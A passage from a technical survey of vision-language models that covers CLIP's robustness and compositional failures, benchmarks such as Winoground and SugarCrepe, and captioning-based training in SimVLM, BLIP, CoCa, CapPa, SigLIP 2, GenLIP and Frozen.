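| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from matching class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had no text encoder, yet its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Prompts and contrastive training did not explain the robustness either. Over a hundred prompt variations produced no real gain, and contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone produced little or none. Earlier work had found that a larger sample of the same kind of images raises accuracy without raising effective robustness. Fang and colleagues therefore credited the variety of the training images.

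Language therefore plays an indirect but important role in robustness. Captions let researchers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them consistently. Even the labels for the model without a text encoder came from searching captions. For training on known classes, though, real captions were worse than class names. On the recovered Flickr images, a CLIP model trained on sentences such as "A photo of a dog" reached 50.5% on ImageNet, 19 points more than one trained on the original text.

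### Were the test images already in the training data?

A large web dataset may contain the test images. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The largest resulting gain in overall score was 0.6 points, on a dataset of birds. But a training set can also contain thousands of sketches that closely resemble the test sketches without being copies.

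In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this question using LAION-400M and found that similarity clearly mattered. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of test sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

They then removed LAION's advantage over ImageNet. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than any picture in ImageNet's training set, which removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, so the CLIP model still had an effective robustness of roughly 31 points.

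Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness to sketches. The experiment doesn't show how well CLIP would handle sketches if it had never seen one, because many less similar drawings stayed in the training set. CLIP may combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't determine whether it does.

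### How often a concept appears

A model can cope with unfamiliar styles and still need many examples of each kind of object. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurs in the data used to train CLIP models. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture.

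Across four training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, b. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds b points, but the next b points take another 9,000 examples, and the b after that another 90,000. This helps explain why MetaCLIP's cap on common queries worked, because a thousand extra pairs help a rare concept far more than a common one.

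The relationship held after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. It is still a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, such as many being species that look much like their relatives. To test rare concepts directly, the researchers collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least frequent ones, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on this set than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was smaller for the most capable models.

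These results are evidence against calling CLIP "zero-shot" in the older sense of recognizing categories absent from training, but not in the newer sense. A user can type any class name, but the classifier's accuracy is limited by how well the training data covered that class.

### Why matching captions need not teach word order

Naming an object is easier than describing how objects relate. If a photograph's caption is "the horse eats the grass" and the other captions in the batch are about weddings, cars or kitchens, a model can usually pick the right one from the words "horse" and "grass" alone.

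A contrastive model can bring its loss close to zero without representing who does what to whom. Suppose its text encoder just adds up one vector per word. "The horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" then get the same embedding, so every image is equally similar to both. Say a photograph of a horse eating grass has a similarity of 0.30 to that embedding and 0.10 to every other caption in a batch of 32,768. At a logit scale of 100, the true caption gets a probability of 0.99993 and the loss is 0.00007, which leaves training almost nothing to correct.

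If the reversed caption were in the batch, the two captions would split the probability evenly and the loss would rise to 0.69. This almost never happens, because people rarely write captions that describe grass eating a horse.

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer and could represent word order, but the training loss does little to encourage this. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary retrieval tests would expose the problem. They shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30K captions, and most models became only slightly worse at finding the right picture. Cutting each picture into nine pieces and rearranging them also had little effect.

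Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, identify a second cause in the design of the encoders, which each compress their input to a single vector and so mix the features of different objects. A vector that records "black", "blue", "jacket" and "sky" may not record which colour goes with which thing. Pham and colleagues say this information is lost completely, which may be too strong. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to the comparison between image and text rather than to either embedding alone.

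### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (2022) consists of 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for each picture, the image score if it picks the right picture for each caption, and the group score if it does both. Random scoring would succeed on 25%, 25% and 17% of items, respectively.

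On the items whose two pictures come from the same series, people had a group score of 91%, while CLIP, LXMERT and the larger version of UNITER all scored zero. On another subset, made up of symbolic images, people scored 93%, UNITER 18%, and CLIP and LXMERT 4% each. Scores below chance are expected from a model that ignores word order. If two captions have nearly the same embedding, the model picks the same picture for both and fails the item. LXMERT and UNITER also did poorly, which shows that cross-attention between words and image regions doesn't solve the problem by itself.

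Both subsets contain only a few dozen items, and Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger and narrower test, ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. Most cases pair a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and its reversal, so random guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 62% at matching attributes to objects, 61% on relations expressed by verbs and 56% on spatial relations. BLIP, a model that also learns to write captions, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

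Examples like this one expose a flaw in ARO. They can be solved without the picture, because grass doesn't eat horses. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ARO and similar benchmarks with two language models that never saw the images, one rating how plausible a sentence is and the other rating its grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, a blind model beat all 17 of the CLIP models tested. Simple rules had generated the wrong captions, often producing odd phrases such as "olives and grapes inside a plate".

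*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how common wording can distort results when a model scores captions by the probability of generating them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of text t given image i is proportional to P(i | t) · P(t), where P(i | t) measures how well the image fits the text and P(t) measures how common the text is regardless of the image. On ARO, P(t) alone often gives the right answer. Scoring by P(t | i) was near perfect on some ARO tasks but poor on Winoground, where both captions are meant to be sensible. Dividing the score by P(t)^α, with α between 0 and 1, removes some or all of the bias toward common text.

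The flaw makes high ARO scores unreliable as evidence of success, but CLIP's low scores are still evidence of a weakness, since CLIP failed even with a shortcut available.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to keep models from choosing the correct caption by plausibility or grammar alone, without using the image. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions for COCO pictures, and people removed any that were true. The researchers then discarded examples until the correct caption was no more likely than the wrong one to get the higher plausibility or grammar score. The final set has 7,512 examples, in which the wrong caption replaces a word, adds one or swaps two.

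Swaps were the hardest kind of change for a small OpenAI CLIP model (ViT-B/32) in tests by Pham and colleagues. It scored 80.0% on replacements, 73.0% on additions and 62.7% on swaps. Guessing gives 50% on each. Only swaps keep the same words in both captions. With the other two kinds, a model that ignores word order can still reject a caption that mentions a cat when the picture doesn't show one.

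### When a written word overrides the object

CLIP's ability to read creates another weakness. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This kind of typographic attack requires only pen and paper, with no access to the model.

The mistake is unsurprising given how the model is trained. Text beside a web image often repeats words visible in it, such as the name on a product or the title on a book cover, so reading those words helps a model find the matching caption. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learned to read digitally rendered text well, and that datasets requiring this were among those where its features most clearly beat the best ImageNet model's. But the loss does not distinguish between an image of an object and an image of its name if both have the same caption. In a zero-shot classifier, a written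 word can therefore raise the score of the class it names, even when the image shows a different object.

### Hard negatives and their cost

An obvious fix for the horse example is to add the reversed caption to the batch. Wrong answers chosen to resemble the right one are called hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP with captions whose words had been rearranged and with very similar pictures, so that the model had to learn finer differences.

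Pham and colleagues compared such fixes on SugarCrepe and on a stricter successor, SugarCrepe++. SugarCrepe++ pairs each picture with two correct captions, worded differently, and one wrong caption. A model must rank both correct captions above the wrong one, and random scoring does this a third of the time. Their own fix, C²LIP, starts from SigLIP and uses no hard negatives.

| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | ImageNet, zero-shot |
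|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 65.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned on the same data as C²LIP | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| C²LIP | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

NegCLIP improved on both tests, but its ImageNet accuracy was 7.6 points below that of the CLIP model in the first row. DAC-LLM, which combines hard negatives with detailed machine-written captions, did almost as well as NegCLIP on SugarCrepe but no better than chance on SugarCrepe++. It had evidently learned to spot the kind of wrong caption it trained on, but not to recognise a correct caption worded differently. Hsieh and colleagues had already found that older tests greatly overstated the gains from hard negatives.

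C²LIP relies on short phrases instead. A long caption is easy to match from a few of its words, but many pictures contain both a couch and something red, so matching "a red couch" requires connecting the colour with the object. Standard language software extracts such noun phrases from each caption, and training adds two terms to SigLIP's loss:

L = L_SigLIP + L_phrase + 0.01 · L_attention

The L_phrase loss matches the embedding of the whole image with each of its phrases. In L_attention, the phrase is a query over the image patches, and the loss compares the phrase with the resulting weighted sum of patches. This trains the encoder to connect colours with objects before it compresses the image to one vector. These extra steps are used only in training, so the finished model runs exactly like SigLIP.

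The average SugarCrepe score rose from 79.5% to 81.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 3 million images, to 85.3% with the phrase loss and to 85.6% with both terms. Most of the improvement came from the phrase loss. Retrieval also improved, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Pham and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the narrower fine-tuning data, but in their control, ordinary fine-tuning on that data lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the data matters little.

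Noun phrases also solve only part of the original problem. "The horse eats the grass" and its reversal contain the same two noun phrases, so the added losses don't directly teach the model who eats whom. C²LIP scored 78.8% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, but only 67.3% when it swapped two objects.

### One checkpoint or the whole method?

Many of these tests used OpenAI's original models, so a low score might reflect their particular data and size. Pham and colleagues' results for larger models help separate the effects of data and size. On SugarCrepe++ swaps, a large ViT trained on LAION-400M scored 45.8%, about the same as OpenAI's much smaller model. A large SigLIP scored 55.6%, slightly more than C²LIP, without any changes meant to improve compositionality and while keeping an ImageNet accuracy of 80.5%. CLIPS, a large model trained on a billion-image dataset with rewritten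 captions, reached 59.4%. Contrastive models of similar size can thus differ by more than 13 points, but the best of these still fails on about four in ten swaps.

Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, found an even larger spread on a task with abstract shapes. A person describes one of 12 tangrams, black silhouettes made from the same seven pieces, and the model has to pick out the one described. The descriptions are informal, like "spy vs. spy guy walking with a flag". Random guessing has an accuracy of 8.3%, and people reach 77 to 80%.

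| Model | Correct tangram |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 15.0–15.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 17.8% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 26.2% |
| SigLIP, base | 31.9% |
| SigLIP, large | 39.5% |

Prompt wording doesn't explain the gap, since adding a phrase such as "a black tangram silhouette of" lowered the accuracy of both OpenAI models by 5 to 6 points. The same two models scored 20.6% and 25.3% on a separate set of 1,013 tangrams, with 12 choices per trial, so the result isn't limited to the original 12 shapes.

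Bingham concludes that weak performance on this task is specific to particular models and isn't inherent in contrastive training. The comparison supports this for the difference between CLIP and SigLIP, although it doesn't show whether that difference comes from SigLIP's loss, smaller image patches or training data. The evidence is weaker for the remaining gap between models and people, because the best contrastive model still found the right shape only half as often as people did.

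## SimVLM, BLIP and CoCa: learning to write the caption (2021–2022)

A dual encoder such as CLIP can rank existing texts against an image but cannot write new ones. It could answer "What is the man holding?" only by comparing the picture with a list of possible answers. SimVLM, BLIP and CoCa each added a text decoder, a transformer that writes one token at a time, and trained it with the captioning loss, the cross-entropy of predicting each token of a caption from the image and the earlier tokens. OpenAI had tried this kind of training before CLIP and dropped it because the model learned too slowly.

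### SimVLM: the picture as the start of the text

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *SimVLM*, treated a picture as the opening of a document. The training sequence consists of image patches followed by the caption, and training cuts the caption at a random point. Everything before the cut is the prefix, and the model has to write the rest. If the sequence is x₁ to x_T and the cut falls just before position p, the loss is

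L = −Σₜ₌ₚᵀ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Every position inside the prefix can attend to every other, while each token after the cut can attend only to what came before it. If the caption is "a brown dog on a beach" and the cut falls after "brown", the model reads the picture and "a brown" in both directions, then predicts "dog", "on", "a" and "beach". The cut never falls inside the picture, so the loss covers only text.

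This objective, called prefix language modelling, also works on text without pictures. Google trained SimVLM on batches that each combined 4,096 image-text pairs from ALIGN's dataset with 512 text-only web documents. The model didn't need the object detector or the multiple losses that earlier fusion models relied on. After fine-tuning, the largest version scored 80.3% on VQAv2, compared with 76.6% for VinVL.

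Most systems at the time treated VQAv2 as classification over 3,129 common answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of SimVLM to classify this way and another to write its answers as free text. The two versions scored almost the same overall, with 77.2% for classifying and 77.0% for writing. But on questions whose best answer was missing from the list, the writing version scored 30.3% and the classifying version 17.5%.

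Another experiment tested whether a skill learned from text would carry over to pictures. The researchers fine-tuned SimVLM on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, then replaced the first sentence with a photograph. The model was right 73.9% of the time, not far below the 78.3% of UNITER, which had trained on photographs for this task. Without the photograph, SimVLM's accuracy fell to about 34%, close to guessing among three options.

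Without fine-tuning, SimVLM's captions for COCO pictures had a CIDEr score of 32.2, which rose to 131.3 after training on 1% of COCO's training data. This gain suggests that the model could already recognise much of what the pictures showed and mainly lacked COCO's style of description. The pretrained model could also complete a sentence about a picture, but it failed to give meaningful answers to real questions, so a written request was not yet a reliable way to give it a task. Wang and colleagues blamed the short, noisy alt-text. After further training on Wikipedia's images and text, the model gave relevant answers, though they show this only through examples.

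### ALBEF and BLIP: matching, checking and writing

SimVLM also lacks CLIP's fast search because it has no separate vector for a caption. Researchers at Salesforce looked for a way to keep that speed while letting words and image regions interact.

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced their first model, ALBEF, in *Align before Fuse*. It applies a contrastive loss to the separate image and text embeddings before further layers combine them through cross-attention. These layers learn to recover hidden words. Because a caption may fit more than one picture in a batch, ALBEF also uses a slowly changing copy of the network, the momentum model, to produce softer targets that can give such a caption partial credit.

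Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, replaced hidden-word prediction with a captioning loss, so that the model could write. BLIP's text transformer works in three modes, each with its own loss:

| Loss | What the text transformer reads | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | The caption alone | Produce a vector close to that of the right image |
| Matching | The whole caption, with cross-attention to the image | Decide whether caption and image belong together |
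| Captioning | The earlier words, with cross-attention to the image | Predict the next word |

Following ALBEF, BLIP uses the contrastive loss to find harder examples for the matching loss. It is more likely to pick a wrong caption for the yes-or-no test if the caption's embedding is close to the image's. These wrong captions are real ones from the same batch, unlike NegCLIP's rearranged captions.

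The three modes share all their weights except those of the self-attention layers, because reading a complete sentence and predicting the next word require different patterns of attention. Sharing the self-attention weights as well lowered retrieval of COCO captions from 78.4% to 77.3%. Sharing no weights gave 78.3% but increased the model from 252 million to 361 million parameters.

The division of labour also helps with search. BLIP first uses the contrastive embeddings to select 256 candidates from COCO, then uses the slower matching mode to rank only those. After fine-tuning, a version pretrained on 14 million images found the right COCO picture for a caption 63.1% of the time. ALIGN had reached 59.9% after pretraining on 1.8 billion pairs. BLIP-2 later reused the three losses to train its connector.

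### Replacing noisy alt-text

BLIP can both write a caption and judge one, and Li and colleagues used these two abilities to clean its own training data. The procedure, called CapFilt, has four steps:

1. Pretrain BLIP on web images and their alt-text, together with some human-written captions.
2. Fine-tune one copy on COCO to write captions, and another to decide whether a caption fits an image.
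3. Have the first copy write a new caption for every web image, and the second discard both web texts and new captions that don't fit.
4. Train a new model on the surviving pairs and the human-written captions.

In one example, the web text for a photograph was "from bridge near my house", and the generated caption described a flock of birds over a lake at sunset. Only the caption is much use for learning what birds look like. But replacing web text with generated captions can lose information. In another example, the web text gave the history of a castle built in 1180, and the generated caption mentioned only a large building with a lot of windows.

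With 14 million images, CapFilt raised retrieval of the right COCO caption from 78.4% to 80.6%. Using only the captioner or only the filter raised it to between 79% and 80%. Longer training did not explain the improvement, although the cleaned dataset had 24.7 million texts and the original had 15.3 million. When the researchers repeated the original texts to match the larger number, retrieval was 78.3%.

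More varied captions worked better, even when more of them were wrong. When the captioner used the most probable wording, the filter rejected 19% of its captions. Sampling words at random from the likely ones raised this to 25% but also improved the final model, from 79.6% to 80.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that safe, common captions add little new information. They also found that the captioner and the filter should not share weights. With shared weights, the filter rejected only 8% of the texts, apparently because it missed the same errors that the captioner made.

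Part of the benefit may be specific to these tests. Both copies were fine-tuned on COCO, so the new captions probably resembled COCO's, and much of the evaluation used COCO or similar photographs. The general method is still in use, and later versions of it produced the rewritten captions used for FineViT and Omni-Encoder.

### CoCa: two losses from one decoder

BLIP runs its text transformer three times for each image-text pair, once per loss. ALBEF needs two passes, because predicting hidden words requires a masked caption, while the contrastive loss requires the full one. *CoCa* (Contrastive Captioner), by Yu and colleagues, computes both a contrastive and a captioning loss in a single pass.

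CoCa splits its decoder in half. The lower layers have self-attention but no cross-attention, so they process the caption without access to the image. A learned marker is added to the end of the caption, and the lower half's output at that position summarizes the caption and serves as the text embedding for the contrastive loss. The upper layers add cross-attention to the image and predict the caption's tokens.

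One pass is enough because neither half lets a token attend to later ones. When the model processes "a brown dog on a beach", its state at "brown" contains nothing about "dog", so it has to predict "dog" without having read it. An encoder that reads in both directions, like BERT, would mix "dog" into the state at "brown", and the model could copy the word instead of predicting it. The marker can still attend to the whole sentence because it comes last.

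The two losses also need different representations of the image. The contrastive loss requires one vector for the whole image, while the captioning decoder benefits from many vectors that preserve local detail. CoCa produces both with attentional poolers, each of which is a single attention layer with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query returns a weighted sum of the image encoder's outputs. The captioning pooler has 256 queries, and the contrastive pooler has one. In the final design, the contrastive pooler takes the captioning pooler's output as its input.

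When Yu and colleagues cut the captioning pooler to a single query, the VQA score fell from 69.0% to 64.4%. With 32 queries it was 68.2%. Compressing a picture to one vector therefore discards information needed to answer questions about it, which is consistent with the failures of single-vector models on attributes and relations.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = 2 · L_captioning + 1 · L_contrastive

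The weights are not critical. Equal weights lowered the VQA score by 0.4 points and left zero-shot accuracy almost unchanged. A test with a small version of CoCa shows what each loss contributes:

| Training loss | ImageNet, zero-shot | VQA | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 70.7% | 59.2% | 1.00 |
| Captioning only | not tested | 68.9% | 1.17 |
| Both | 71.6% | 69.0% | 1.18 |

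CoCa gets nearly all of its VQA score from the captioning loss. A model trained with only the contrastive loss needed extra layers to combine image and question, and still scored almost ten points lower. Adding the contrastive loss to captioning raised the VQA score by only 0.1 points, but it provides the text embeddings that make fast zero-shot classification and retrieval possible. Captioning also slightly improved zero-shot accuracy.

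The small difference in the cost column understates how much compute the contrastive loss adds, because the captioning-only version kept the text-only half of the decoder, which exists to serve that loss. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) that a decoder designed only for captioning could omit those layers and run faster.

The full CoCa model has 2.1 billion parameters, about half of them in the image encoder. After fine-tuning, it scored 82.3% on VQAv2 and 120.6 on NoCaps, ahead of SimVLM's 80.3% and 110.3. For VQA, however, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the decoder's output to choose from a fixed set of answers, so CoCa achieved its record score without generating text.

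### How labels became captions

CoCa is best known for its 86.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for CLIP. The captioning loss probably explains little of this difference, since it added only 0.9 points in the small-scale test. Encoder size is not the main cause either, because CoCa-Large scored 84.8% with an image encoder the same size as CLIP's ViT-L.

Half of each CoCa training batch came from ALIGN's web pairs and half from JFT-3B, Google's private collection of about 3 billion labelled images. Yu and colleagues turned the labels into text by shuffling an image's label names, joining them and adding one of CLIP's prompts. A picture of a cat might get the caption "a photo of the cat, animal". CoCa could then train on both halves in the same way, without a separate classification layer.

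Turning the labels into text lost little accuracy. When trained on JFT alone, a model that wrote the labels as text produced features that scored 82.1% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 81.0% for an ordinary classifier's features. After fine-tuning, the model that wrote labels scored 84.9% and the ordinary classifier 85.1%.

The labels greatly affect what a zero-shot score means, though. CoCa saw billions of images captioned with category names in the same format as the test prompts, while CLIP learned from far less regular web text. Google removed 3.6 million images that were too close to the test data, and CoCa didn't use ImageNet's training labels, so its result is zero-shot in the newer sense. But CoCa also trained on about 33 billion pairs, compared with CLIP's 12.8 billion, so the result does not show that captioning and contrast together beat contrast alone by ten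 points.

BASIC, an earlier Google model, is a closer comparison. It also used JFT and ALIGN's data, with a classification stage followed by a contrastive one, and scored 85.7%. CoCa scored 0.6 points higher with fewer parameters and a single training stage.

### CapPa: captioning without contrast

Since the captioning loss accounted for most of CoCa's performance on VQA, the contrastive loss might be unnecessary for training an image encoder. The earlier papers don't provide a fair test of this, because their models differed in data, size and training time. Tschannen and colleagues trained captioning and contrastive models on the same billion English image-text pairs, for 9 billion examples each and with nearly the same compute. Both kinds of model used standard Vision Transformers as image encoders.

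In plain captioning, later words often teach the image encoder less than early ones because the decoder can guess them from the preceding text. After "golden gate", for example, it can predict "bridge" without using the image. CapPa, an improved version of this method, removes this help for 75% of the training examples by replacing all the words in the decoder's input with blanks. The decoder then has to predict the entire caption at once from the image. Unlike bag-of-words prediction, this requires each word to be in the right position. With ten labelled images per class, the change raised a base-size model's ImageNet accuracy from 57.2% to 59.1%.

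The researchers then froze the large image encoders and trained new components on top:

| Test of the frozen encoder (ViT-L/14) | CapPa | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet, classifier with attention pooling | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 125.8 | 123.2 |
| VQAv2 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| Questions about text in images | 65.6% | 61.3% |

The first two rows show how much the choice of test matters. Contrastive training relies on a single image vector, which favours features that a linear classifier can separate. A captioning encoder spreads information over many vectors. Once the classifier could learn to combine these vectors, the difference on ImageNet nearly disappeared. CapPa did better than the contrastive model on captioning and question answering.

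It was also far more sensitive to wording. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, a base-size CapPa scored 83.1%, compared with 63.2% for the matching contrastive model and 68.6% for a much larger OpenCLIP model. A captioner assigns a probability to each word in order, so swapping words can change a caption's score.

CapPa's near-perfect ARO scores are much weaker evidence. A decoder trained on the same alt-text without images scored 86.2% on ARO's relations, while CapPa scored 86.7%. The SugarCrepe result also depends on the captioner's decoder, so it doesn't show how much word-order ability remains when another model uses only the image encoder.

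### SigLIP 2: adding captions and locations to matching

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), Google's next widely used encoder, kept both kinds of training by combining SigLIP's sigmoid loss with a text decoder's loss at equal weight. The decoder learns to caption the whole image, to give the coordinates of a box around a described region, and to describe the region inside a given box. For half of the whole-image captions, it predicts all the tokens at once, as in CapPa.

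The researchers produced the boxes automatically by extracting short phrases from the alt-text and having an object detector locate them in the images. In the last fifth of training, they added two losses that use images without text. One trains the encoder to infer features of the full image from a small part of it, and the other to infer the features of hidden patches.

A large SigLIP 2 scored 82.5% on ImageNet, two points above SigLIP at the same resolution. The improvement was much greater in locating an object from a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt". For this test, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a small new decoder to draw the box:

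| Large encoder | Main training signal | Correct boxes, RefCOCO validation |
|---|---|---|
| CapPa | Captions | 64.2% |
| SigLIP | Matching | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching, captions and locations, with extra image losses | 86.0% |
| LocCa | Captions and locations | 88.3% |

Predicting locations teaches an encoder where things are, with or without a contrastive loss, but captioning alone evidently doesn't, since CapPa did slightly worse than SigLIP. Tschannen and colleagues suspect that LocCa stayed ahead of SigLIP 2 because it trained only on English text. It is harder to tell why SigLIP 2 scored better on ImageNet, because its data and image losses also changed.

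Google discarded SigLIP 2's decoder after training, so users get a dual encoder that, like CLIP, can rank text but can't write it. Captioning served only as a training signal, as it had in VirTex.

### GenLIP: training the encoder to write

Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, introduced GenLIP, which has neither a contrastive loss nor a separate decoder. It puts image patches and caption tokens through one transformer. All patches attend to each other, each caption token attends to the patches and the earlier tokens, and the loss covers only the caption tokens. This is close to SimVLM's objective with the prefix always ending where the caption starts. After training, the text-specific parts are dropped and the transformer serves as an image encoder for a large language model (LLM).

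The simple design initially led to a shortcut. The transformer packed information about the whole picture into a few positions, and the words attended mainly to those. This was enough for captioning but left poor features elsewhere in the image. GenLIP counters it with a gate on each attention layer. For an input X and attention output A, the layer passes on

σ(XW + b) ⊙ A

where W and b are learned, σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two terms element by element. The layer can thus reduce the output of an attention operation that contributes little. With a classifier trained on the frozen features, a mid-sized model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without gates and more than 83% with them.

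Fang and colleagues connected frozen encoders to an LLM with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the results of 14 tests of captioning, reading text and answering questions:

| Encoder, about 0.4 billion parameters | Average with an LLM | ImageNet, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 60.6 | 88.9% |
| GenLIP, first stage | 58.9 | 84.3% |
| GenLIP, second stage | 62.6 | 83.1% |

GenLIP overtook SigLIP 2 only after a second stage of training on 39 million images with long captions, kept at their original aspect ratios. Much of its advantage came from documents and charts. The second stage made it slightly worse on ImageNet, where SigLIP 2 was already well ahead.

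GenLIP trained on 8 billion examples and SigLIP 2 on 40 billion, but these counts overstate the difference in efficiency because GenLIP's captions were longer. Its first-stage examples averaged about 270 tokens, of which 196 were image patches and more than 70 were caption text. SigLIP 2 limits its text to 64 tokens, and ordinary alt-text is usually far shorter. In a more controlled test on 2 billion examples from one dataset of rewritten captions, GenLIP averaged 57.2, an encoder-decoder captioner 55.9 and a basic SigLIP 54.4. Both generative models beat SigLIP on equal data, but by less than three points, and the dataset may have favored them because detailed captions give a model more to learn from when it is trained to write them.

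Starting from a pretrained language model didn't help. Fang and colleagues trained an encoder with the architecture of a small LLM, once from the LLM's weights and once from scratch. The version trained from scratch averaged 56.0, and the other 54.8. In the CapPa experiments, using a frozen language model as the decoder had lowered ImageNet accuracy with ten examples per class from 48.7% to 42.8%. A decoder that already predicts words well may rely less on the image encoder, so the encoder learns less. LXMERT had the same problem when it started from BERT.

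### Why OpenAI's comparison favoured matching

These results need not contradict OpenAI's finding that matching was about twelve times as efficient as captioning, because OpenAI measured how quickly a model became a good zero-shot classifier, and captioners are still weak at that. A captioner classifies a picture by calculating how likely it would be to write each class name, and it has to repeat this for every name and every image. The result also depends partly on how common the name is in ordinary text. Tschannen and colleagues confirmed that captioning lagged behind in zero-shot classification, although the gap narrowed as models and training runs grew.

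The image encoder mattered too. OpenAI had used a ResNet-50. In CapPa's comparison of the two methods after 900 million training examples, captioning trailed matching most in zero-shot accuracy with that architecture. The gap was much smaller with a Vision Transformer, especially one with small patches, which give the decoder more image vectors to attend to. With ten labelled examples per class, captioning and matching were about equal on a ViT-B/16. OpenAI's captioner also had a relatively heavy text transformer, while CapPa's decoder has only half as many layers as its encoder.

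OpenAI's choice was therefore reasonable for a model meant to classify and search without further training, but its experiment didn't show that captioning produces worse image features. A captioning encoder can also be adapted for zero-shot classification after pretraining. Tschannen and colleagues froze the large CapPa encoder and trained a text encoder to match it, which gave 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% when they did the same with the contrastive encoder. The contrastive model was still better at retrieval. With its original text encoder, it found the right COCO picture for 48.1% of captions, compared with 45.4% for CapPa with its added text encoder.

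## Frozen and Flamingo: images as input to a language model (2021–2022)

SimVLM and CoCa trained their own text decoders, mostly on short captions. By 2021, language models trained on far more text could answer questions, recall facts and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers at DeepMind therefore tried to give such a model images as input without changing its weights. Their systems, Frozen and Flamingo, feed the image into the language model in different places, and later designers had to choose between the two methods.

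### Frozen: a picture as two word embeddings

The layers of a language model accept any vector the size of a token's embedding, even one that doesn't stand for a word. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder to produce such vectors. Their language model had 7 billion parameters and had learned only from web text. The image encoder, a ResNet trained from scratch, reduces a picture to one vector. A linear layer maps that vector to 8,192 numbers, which the language model reads as two embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. Two embeddings worked better than one or four.

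The two embeddings form a prefix to the caption y₁, …, y_L. Training maximises

log p(y | x) = Σₗ log p_θ(yₗ | i₁, i₂, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), where (i₁, i₂) = v_φ(x)

θ denotes the language model's weights, which stay fixed, and φ denotes the weights of the image encoder v. The gradient still passes back through the fixed layers. If the language model gives "dog" a low probability after "a brown", the gradient shows how to change i₁ and i₂ to raise it, and training adjusts the encoder accordingly. The encoder learned this way from the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions.

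Each training example had one picture and one caption, but a user can place several pictures anywhere in the prompt, since the language model simply reads a sequence of embeddings. This makes few-shot prompting possible, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples (or "shots") before the real question. On VQAv2, the results were modest:

| Version | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
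| Frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Blind control, trained on blacked-out images | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned on the captions too | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |

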